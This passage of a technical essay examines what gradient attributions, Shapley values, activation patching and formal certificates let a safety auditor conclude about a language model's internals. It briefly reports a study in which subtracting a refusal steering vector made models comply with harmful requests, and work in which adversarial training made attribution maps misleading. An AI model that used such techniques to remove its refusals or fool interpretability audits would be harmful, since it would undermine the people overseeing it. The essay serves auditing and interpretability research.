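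The theorem also assumes that the question is about small changes around x. An auditor may instead want to know what happens if x is swapped for x′. With one feature, the complete score is exactly this effect, apart from sign. For example, all three functions in the table change by 1 between 0 and 2 and have a score of 1. If a model adds up one function per feature, each score likewise equals the effect of swapping that feature. Activation patching measures the effect of this kind of swap, so the theorem is not an objection to it.

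However, interaction between components brings back a similar limit. The function t₁t₂ and the backup function, t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂, both treat the two components alike and have a joint effect of 1, so any complete method that satisfies symmetry gives each component a score of 1/2 in both functions. But patching component 1 alone changes the metric by 0 in t₁t₂ and by 1 in the backup function. By the same hypothesis-testing argument as before, if both functions are possible, no test based on such scores can beat random guessing at whether a single patch has an effect. This version of the argument involves only full patches, so it needs no claim about behaviour near x. One extra forward pass, which measures F(1, 0), shows whether patching component 1 alone has an effect.

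### Restricted models and narrower tasks

One reply to results of this kind is to restrict the models that the user considers possible. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with a class of functions that represents the user's background knowledge. The prediction at x rules out functions with a different output there, and the explanation rules out functions that would have received a different explanation. The paper calls an explanation informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other points, it reduces the number of prediction patterns that the remaining functions can produce on those points.

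By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this result covers the gradient too. Both methods remain uninformative even when a user has any finite number of explanations. They become informative on simpler classes, gradients for functions with small gradients and curvature, and SHAP scores for trees of limited depth.

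How much a user can infer from a SHAP score depends on what they already know about the model. Suppose the user knows that a decision tree returns only 0 or 1 and that its only feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the tree returns 1 at x = 0.8 with a SHAP score of 0.3, its average output must be 0.7. If the user also knows that the tree makes a single split, it must return 0 below 0.3 and 1 above it. If the tree can have any depth, the regions where it returns 1 could lie almost anywhere, as long as they include 0.8 and cover 70% of the range.

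A bound on curvature plays the same role for patches. If the gradient estimate is 1 and the curvature along the patch never exceeds 0.5 in size, the true isolated effect must lie between 0.75 and 1.25. Without a bound, the true effect could have any value. However, nobody knows such a bound for a large language model, and Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data.

Another reply is to narrow the task to a single decision, such as which features to discard. Practitioners often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and discard features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a feature can score zero on all the data and still influence the output there. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the model's behaviour on those can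 hide the influence. If the average instead covers combinations in which each feature's value is drawn independently, a low average does imply that the feature is safe to discard, although this guarantee does not extend to the size of any individual effect.

Some researchers would change the scores themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) redefines them to avoid all the known cases of unsatisfactory results, and identifies families of classifiers for which the new scores are tractable to compute. Avoiding the known cases does not rule out others. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reject the standard use of Shapley values as lacking rigour and survey logic-based methods as a replacement.

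The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence. It argues that we shouldn't abandon explanation methods just because nobody has perfectly defined what they measure, and it accepts many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for future research. This is a fair answer to the complaint that "importance" is vague. It doesn't answer Bilodeau and colleagues, who ask precise questions and whose theorem concerns whether the scores can answer them.

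*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, about rankings of strongly correlated features. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and one training run produces a model that relies on the first while another run produces an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that stays the same across both runs must misrepresent one of the models unless it ties the two features. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. The suggested remedy is to average attributions over many trained models and accept ties within correlated groups. Averaging suits a scientist studying the data, but it is less useful to an auditor, who usually has to examine one particular model.

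### Faithfulness to a stated set of interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a definition that begins with the experiment instead of the axioms. A user specifies a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful with respect to these if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance.
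- Validity requires training to have prepared the model for the states that the interventions create.

The results in the running examples depend heavily on the chosen family. The table gives the largest error for single patches, then the error when we predict the effect of a joint patch by adding the scores of its two components.

| Scores | Product: t₁²t₂ | Backup: t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂ |
|---|---|---|
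| Isolated effects | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Equal scores of 1/3 (product) or 2/3 (backup) | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 |

Isolated effects are perfectly faithful to single patches, and complete scores are perfectly faithful to the joint patch. If the family contains both the single patches and the joint patch, no pair of scores can achieve a tolerance below 1/3. Because the interaction has size 1, the sizes of the errors on the two single patches and the joint patch must sum to at least 1, so at least one error is 1/3 or more.

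The scores in the last row also minimise infidelity when all three patches are equally likely. Sarpong and Commey describe infidelity as the average squared difference between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change, over a chosen distribution of interventions. These scores add up to 2/3 for the product and 4/3 for the backup, so they violate completeness in both cases.

Madsen and colleagues use the definition to design a model, Steerling-8B, whose structure makes some attributions faithful. A layer near its output represents over 33,000 labelled concepts, and each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Removing a concept's contribution therefore changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. Training also replaces random tokens with a mask, so inputs with masked words resemble those used in training. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B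 scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

The exact agreement holds only for the interventions that the design supports. A word's score is the measured effect of masking that word alone, so the sum of two words' scores may not predict the effect of masking both. A variable's label can also be incomplete. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labelled "sports" may carry hidden information about gender. Its score then correctly predicts how removing it changes the logit but does not explain why.

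Validity is hard to satisfy for models that researchers did not train in this way. Ordinary training does not expose a network to activations spliced from two prompts. Under this definition, an attribution that perfectly predicted the effect of every activation patch would still not count as faithful, even though each patch measures a real effect on the network's output.

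## What an auditor may conclude from each method

A safety auditor usually needs evidence for or against particular claims, each about a different effect, rather than a ranking of every component in a model. Suppose an auditor finds that a model gives worse advice to some users, and suspects one attention head. The auditor may want to claim that the head contributes to this behaviour, that no other component contributes much, that disabling the head would stop the behaviour, or that the model does not use some piece of information, such as the user's nationality. The table shows how far each method supports these claims. The support applies only to the prompts, metric and replacement activations that the auditor chose.

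| | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley | Exact single patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This component contributes | Suggests it | Suggests it | Shows it, if the score isn't zero | Show it, if the effect isn't zero |
| No other component contributes much | No | No | No | Rule out large isolated effects |
| Disabling this one would stop it | Estimates the effect | No | No | Show it |
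| The model does not use this information | No | No | No | No |

### Whether a component contributes

A component contributes if patching it changes the metric under at least one set of other patches. One exact patch with a clear effect is enough to show this. A large gradient estimate only makes the component a candidate, but an auditor can check a candidate with one forward pass and so has little reason to skip the check.

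A nonzero baseline Shapley value also establishes the claim, because it is an average of changes from full patches and would be zero if all those changes were zero. Integrated gradients gives weaker evidence because it uses partial patches. For example, if F = t₁(1 − t₁)t₂, every combination of full patches leaves F at 0, since t₁(1 − t₁) is 0 when t₁ is 0 or 1. Integrated gradients still gives component 1 a score of −1/6 and component 2 a score of 1/6.

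A component can have a real effect on a behaviour that does not need it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. Each input is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the components equal 1. The two copies of x₁ always cancel, so the output equals x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks this equality, so both appear to contribute when patched one at a time, but removing both together leaves the output unchanged.

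Attribution can also measure the wrong effect for this claim. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared a simple attribution with patching in two reward models, which score responses for qualities such as helpfulness. Developers use these scores to train language models. Each reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream. Because the stream is a sum of layer outputs, the attribution applies the same weights to one layer's output to get that layer's share of the score. This direct projection uses no gradient, and it counts what a layer adds to the score directly but ignores how the layer changes later layers.

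In the reward model Skywork, Nadaf patched all 64 attention and neuron layers on one pair of responses that differed in helpfulness. The last three neuron layers had the largest shares of the score, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The first two neuron layers and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. On a pair that differed in correctness, attention layers in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects. Across both models and three qualities, the rank correlation between a layer's share of the score and its patching effect ranged from −0.45 to 0.13.

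Each of these correlations comes from a single pair of responses, so the individual figures are weak evidence. Early layers feed everything after them, so their large patching effects are unsurprising. Nadaf suggests that late layers have small effects because parallel paths compensate for a patch. That can't explain the result for the last neuron layer, since only normalisation and the weighted sum follow it. Perhaps this layer adds about the same amount to the score of both responses, in which case patching it would change little. The study does not test attribution patching, whose gradients do follow effects through later layers.

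### Whether anything else contributes

To claim that no other component contributes much, an auditor needs to know the largest isolated effect among the remaining components and the joint effect of patching them all. Low gradient scores don't establish either one, because saturation can hide a large isolated effect and interactions can make the joint effect even larger. Patching each remaining component separately would measure the isolated effects, but the gradient is used to avoid running all those patches.

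Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical bound on the largest missed effect, which works as follows:

1. Rank the components with AtP\* and set aside the top ones for individual patching.
2. Build a random set from the rest, including each component with probability p. Patch the whole set at once and record the change in the metric. Repeat this many times.
3. For each component, take the average change over the runs that included it and subtract the average over the runs that left it out.
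4. Find the smallest threshold θ for which a t-test rejects, for every component, the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ.

With 99% confidence, θ is an upper bound on the largest missed effect. The procedure needs no correction for testing many components. If one component has an effect of θ or more, the conclusion is wrong only if the test for that component wrongly rejects, which happens at most 1% of the time.

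Every run provides information about every component, which keeps the number of runs low. If effects add up, the standard error of each difference is about √(Σc²/m), where m is the number of runs and Σc² is the sum of the squared effects of the components in the pool. With a million components that each have an effect of 0.001, 10,000 runs on one prompt pair give a standard error of 0.01. That is small enough to rule out a missed effect of 0.1, while patching each component individually would take a million runs. Setting aside the components with the largest effects reduces the standard error by lowering Σc².

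Kramár and colleagues set aside the top 1,024 components in their tests. In one test, they used the bound and found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, which had no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as they added runs.

When components interact, the difference in step 3 estimates component i's average effect across random sets of the other components, which is not exactly its isolated effect. Let S be the other components in a random set, and v(S) the change in the metric from patching S. Components enter the set independently, so S has the same distribution whether or not component i is in the set. The expected difference is therefore the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). With n components in the pool, each S with k members has weight pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ in this average. If p is 1/2, every S has the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and the average is the Banzhaf value. As p approaches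 0, the average approaches the isolated effect, and as p approaches 1, it approaches the last-in effect.

| Expected difference for either component | Product: t₁²t₂ | Backup: t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| p close to 0 (isolated effect) | 0 | 1 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| p = 1/2 (Banzhaf value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| p close to 1 (last-in effect) | 1 | 0 |

Kramár and colleagues used values of 0.01 and 0.03 for p because larger values were worse at finding components with large isolated effects. They show that when components interact only in pairs, the bias for each component is p times its total interaction with the others. A small p therefore suits a bound on isolated effects, but it misses redundant components. When contrasting activations replace clean ones, two redundant components follow the product pattern, so each has an expected difference of only 0.01 at p = 0.01. With three redundant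 components, the expected difference would be 0.0001.

The bound also assumes that the averages in the t-test are roughly normal and unbiased. Kramár and colleagues found by inspection that this tended to hold, and suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the runs, as a more reliable but slower alternative. The bound applies to a component's average effect over prompts. A component that changes the metric by 10 on only one prompt in 1,000 has an average effect of 0.01, so the bound does little to rule out behaviour that a rare phrase triggers.

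Zhang and Wang prove a different kind of bound for the workflow that corrects only flagged components, meaning those whose reliability score is at least a threshold τ. The difference between the sum of the true isolated effects and the sum of the partly corrected estimates is at most:

τ × (total size of the unflagged estimates) + (sum over all components of Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖³/6)

The first term covers the curvature that the workflow leaves uncorrected. If τ is 0.3 and the unflagged estimates have a total size of 2, this term is 0.6. The second term covers the remainders and depends on the constants Lᵢ, which nobody knows for a deployed model. This second term can be the whole error. For the merged product, t³, the estimate and the correction are both 0. L is 6 and the patch has length 1, so the second term is 1, which equals the true effect.

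Even with known constants, this bound applies to the sum of effects measured one component at a time. In the backup function, both gradient estimates are exact, but they add up to 2 while the joint effect is 1. An auditor therefore needs one more run that patches all the remaining components together. In GPT-2 small, patching the 118 heads outside the known circuit together lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so an auditor couldn't claim that only the circuit matters. A small change would be more reassuring, although larger effects could still be cancelling each other out.

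*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) shows how a joint intervention can check a gradient ranking. The paper examines steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that a researcher adds to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Adding its refusal vector made three open models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues scored connections with gradients averaged along a path from the unsteered to the steered state. Almost none of the top connections led into attention queries or keys, which suggests that the vector has little effect through the attention weights.

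Cheng and colleagues then generated whole responses with the steering vector while keeping every attention weight as it was in the unsteered model. Steering became only 8.83% less effective on average, compared with 64% when they froze the value vectors instead. Freezing all the weights at once matters because heads that can compensate for one another could each look unimportant when patched individually.

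With the vector subtracted, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 85% of harmful requests, but this fell to 70% when its attention weights were also frozen. The evidence supports the claim that attention weights contribute little to steering, but not that they contribute nothing. It also covers only the effect of a steering vector, and refusal may work differently in an unmodified model.

### Whether disabling it would stop the behaviour

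Disabling a component means replacing its clean activation while everything else keeps working. The relevant effect is therefore that of patching the component alone in the clean run, and it has to be large enough to change the behaviour. If the patch lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the effect is large, but the model still prefers the same answer.

The gradient estimates the effect of disabling a component, so a large estimate is a reason to run that experiment. Scores that satisfy completeness do not estimate this effect, because they divide a joint effect among components. Experiments that restore a behaviour do not measure it either. In GPT-2 small, for example, restoring the head L9H9 has a much larger effect than disabling it.

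Later components can make up for part of the loss caused by a patch. Kramár and colleagues note that patching may therefore rank a component low even though it adds a lot to the output directly. For a claim about disabling the component, the smaller effect measured by patching is the right figure, since the same compensation would happen after a real removal. The auditor should also test the removal the developer intends to make, because setting an activation to zero, replacing it with an average and swapping it for a contrasting value can have different effects.

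Removing a group of components may stop a behaviour even when removing any single component does not. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit, meaning no part of the network that reproduces the full network's output within a tolerance. If either of two components can sustain a behaviour on its own, the smallest blocking set contains both, while the smallest faithful circuit contains only one. An auditor who disables only that circuit leaves the other component able to sustain the behaviour.

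Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest group that shares at least one component with every blocking set. They use this result to search for minimal circuits, and in their experiments they looked for blocking sets of up to three components. Trying every group of up to three among GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take about 498,000 runs per prompt pair. A blocking set guarantees only that the output moves outside the tolerance, so the auditor still has to check whether the behaviour has stopped.

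### Whether the model uses a piece of information

The claim that a model does not use some information is the hardest to support, because it must hold for every component that could carry the information and every state of the other components. The backup function shows how the obvious experiment fails. Suppose two components can each carry a user's nationality to the output. Let tᵢ be 1 when component i has its clean activation and 0 when it has an activation from a prompt with a different nationality. The metric is F = t₁ + t₂ − t₁t₂, which is 1 in the clean run.

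| State of the two components | F |
|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 |
| Only component 1 replaced | 1 |
| Only component 2 replaced | 1 |
| Both replaced | 0 |

Replacing component 1 in the working model measures its last-in effect, F(1,1) − F(0,1), which is zero. The same is true of component 2. An auditor who clears each component on this evidence will conclude that the model ignores nationality, although nationality determines the whole result. A zero last-in effect shows only that the other components produce the same result without this one. To clear a component completely, the auditor would have to test it with every combination of the others, which takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons for n components.

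A more practical test is to change the information in the prompt and leave the rest of the wording alone. Every activation that carries the information can then change at once, so redundancy can't hide the effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that replacing all the activations in one layer, at every position, has exactly the same effect on the output as replacing the prompt, if the two prompts have the same length and line up word by word. Patching inside the network can therefore help to locate where the model uses the information, but it isn't necessary for detecting that the model uses it. The auditor still needs many prompts, because a model may use nationality only for certain questions, or in ways that cancel out on the prompts tested.

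Attribution scores can't replace this test. Any method that satisfies the dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a component with no effect, but a component can also score zero because its effects cancel or lie beyond a flat region. Whoever trains a model may also be able to make its attributions misleading. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which adversarial manipulation produced arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the predictions.

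### What the certificates cover

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), Hadad et al. (2026), and *Certified Circuits* (2026) attach formal guarantees to patching results or circuits.

| | What it certifies | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Asiaee | The average of a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a behaviour that a patch restores | Random draws from a declared distribution of inputs and interventions |
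| Hadad and colleagues | That a circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's | Every point in a region around chosen inputs, or every replacement activation that such a region can produce |
| *Certified Circuits* | That the discovery procedure returns the same circuit | Versions of one dataset that differ by a limited number of edits |

Researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. This makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid, because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. For example, with 738 random tests, a standard inequality gives an average to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, but only if the researcher doesn't stop early. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at every sample size simultaneously, so the auditor may stop at any point. The auditor may also concentrate on interventions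 that seem likely to fail, as long as the auditor weights each result to correct for how often that kind of intervention was chosen.

Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on sentences with two names and restored the clean activations of small sets of heads in the contrasting run. A set of 13 heads restored about 97% of the clean logit difference on average. Certifying that the average was at least 90% took 102 samples, and certifying at least 95% took 357. Simpler confidence sequences, which don't account for how little the scores vary, needed 1,875 samples for the 90% level.

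The certificate supports the claim that these heads are sufficient for the behaviour, but not the claim that disabling them would stop it. It also reports only an average, and an average of 95% is compatible with complete failure on 5% of prompts. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur on fewer than one prompt in 10,000, an auditor would need to test about 30,000 random prompts without a failure.

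The result also depends on the declared interventions. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping half of the units in one layer. Asiaee then swapped some of the remaining units' activations between images and checked whether the simplified network still gave the same answer as the original. The two agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee states that certifying a metric does not show that it captures the mechanism of interest.

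Hadad and colleagues use proof instead of sampling. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a region of inputs, to check that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance anywhere in that region. For patching, they instead fix the copy's input and take its non-circuit activations from the full network, whose input may vary over the region.

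Circuits found by sampling often failed this test. Only 46.5% of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the region on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 9.5% did on TaxiNet, another image dataset. Circuits built with the verifier passed every time and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components on CIFAR-10 compared with 16. But finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. The experiments used small vision models, and current verifiers can't handle the largest networks. Each proof also applies only to the region around one image.

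*Certified Circuits* addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured when they resampled prompts. It repeats circuit discovery on random subsets of a dataset and makes no decision about components with unclear results. The resulting circuits were smaller than uncertified ones and worked better on unfamiliar data. Stability is useful to an auditor who needs another team to reproduce a finding, but it doesn't establish that the circuit is complete. A discovery method that always misses a saturated component will return the same incomplete circuit every time.

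### Patching as ground truth

Every comparison so far has treated exact patching as the correct answer. Exact patching correctly measures the effect of its intervention, but the intervention may put the network in a state that no prompt would produce, because it combines activations from different real runs that usually wouldn't occur together. The network's response may then involve a pathway that plays no part in normal use.

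How much it matters that an intervention puts the model in an artificial state depends on the auditor's claim. An auditor who proposes to disable a component wants to know what happens in that state, but claims about how the model normally works need more care. Replacing a complete layer avoids an artificial state because the contrasting prompt produces the new state naturally, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one component. For smaller patches, Nadaf's software measures how far a patched activation lies from those seen on ordinary data, relative to their usual spread. It flags distant activations with large effects as possibly spurious. This can detect an unusual activation, but not an unusual combination of activations in different parts of the network.

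The problem is more serious when researchers patch only one direction in an activation, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and the output equals b. Between the prompts, a changes from 0 to 1 and b stays at 0. Patching the whole activation moves it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Patching only the direction that weights a and b equally adds just the part of this change that lies along that direction, which is (1/2, 1/2), so the output rises to 1/2. This seems to show that the direction carries the information to the output, although the network never uses b to represent it.

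In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described this as an interpretability illusion and attributed one published result to such a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed that interpretation in a reply. *Whose Effect Is It?* addresses the disagreement by proving that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example, the perpendicular direction moves the activation by (1/2, −1/2) and the output by −1/2, which cancels the apparent effect.

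Such excesses are common when researchers train a direction to change the output as much as possible. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, one popular training method typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. In tests on 14 models, the study changed only the training objective, replacing one that rewarded ever larger effects with one that targeted the effect of changing the prompt. This brought the learned effects close to that target just before the output. Directions trained with the original objective also had effects at places inside the network where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

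An auditor who uses a learned direction to claim that a model represents an attribute such as a user's nationality should also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. A larger effect from patching the direction alone is not stronger evidence for the claim. If patching the whole activation has no effect, the direction's effect may come from a pathway that the patch itself activated, or real contributions within the activation may cancel. Patching the direction and the rest of the activation separately, then together, shows whether they oppose each other, but not which of them the model uses on ordinary prompts.
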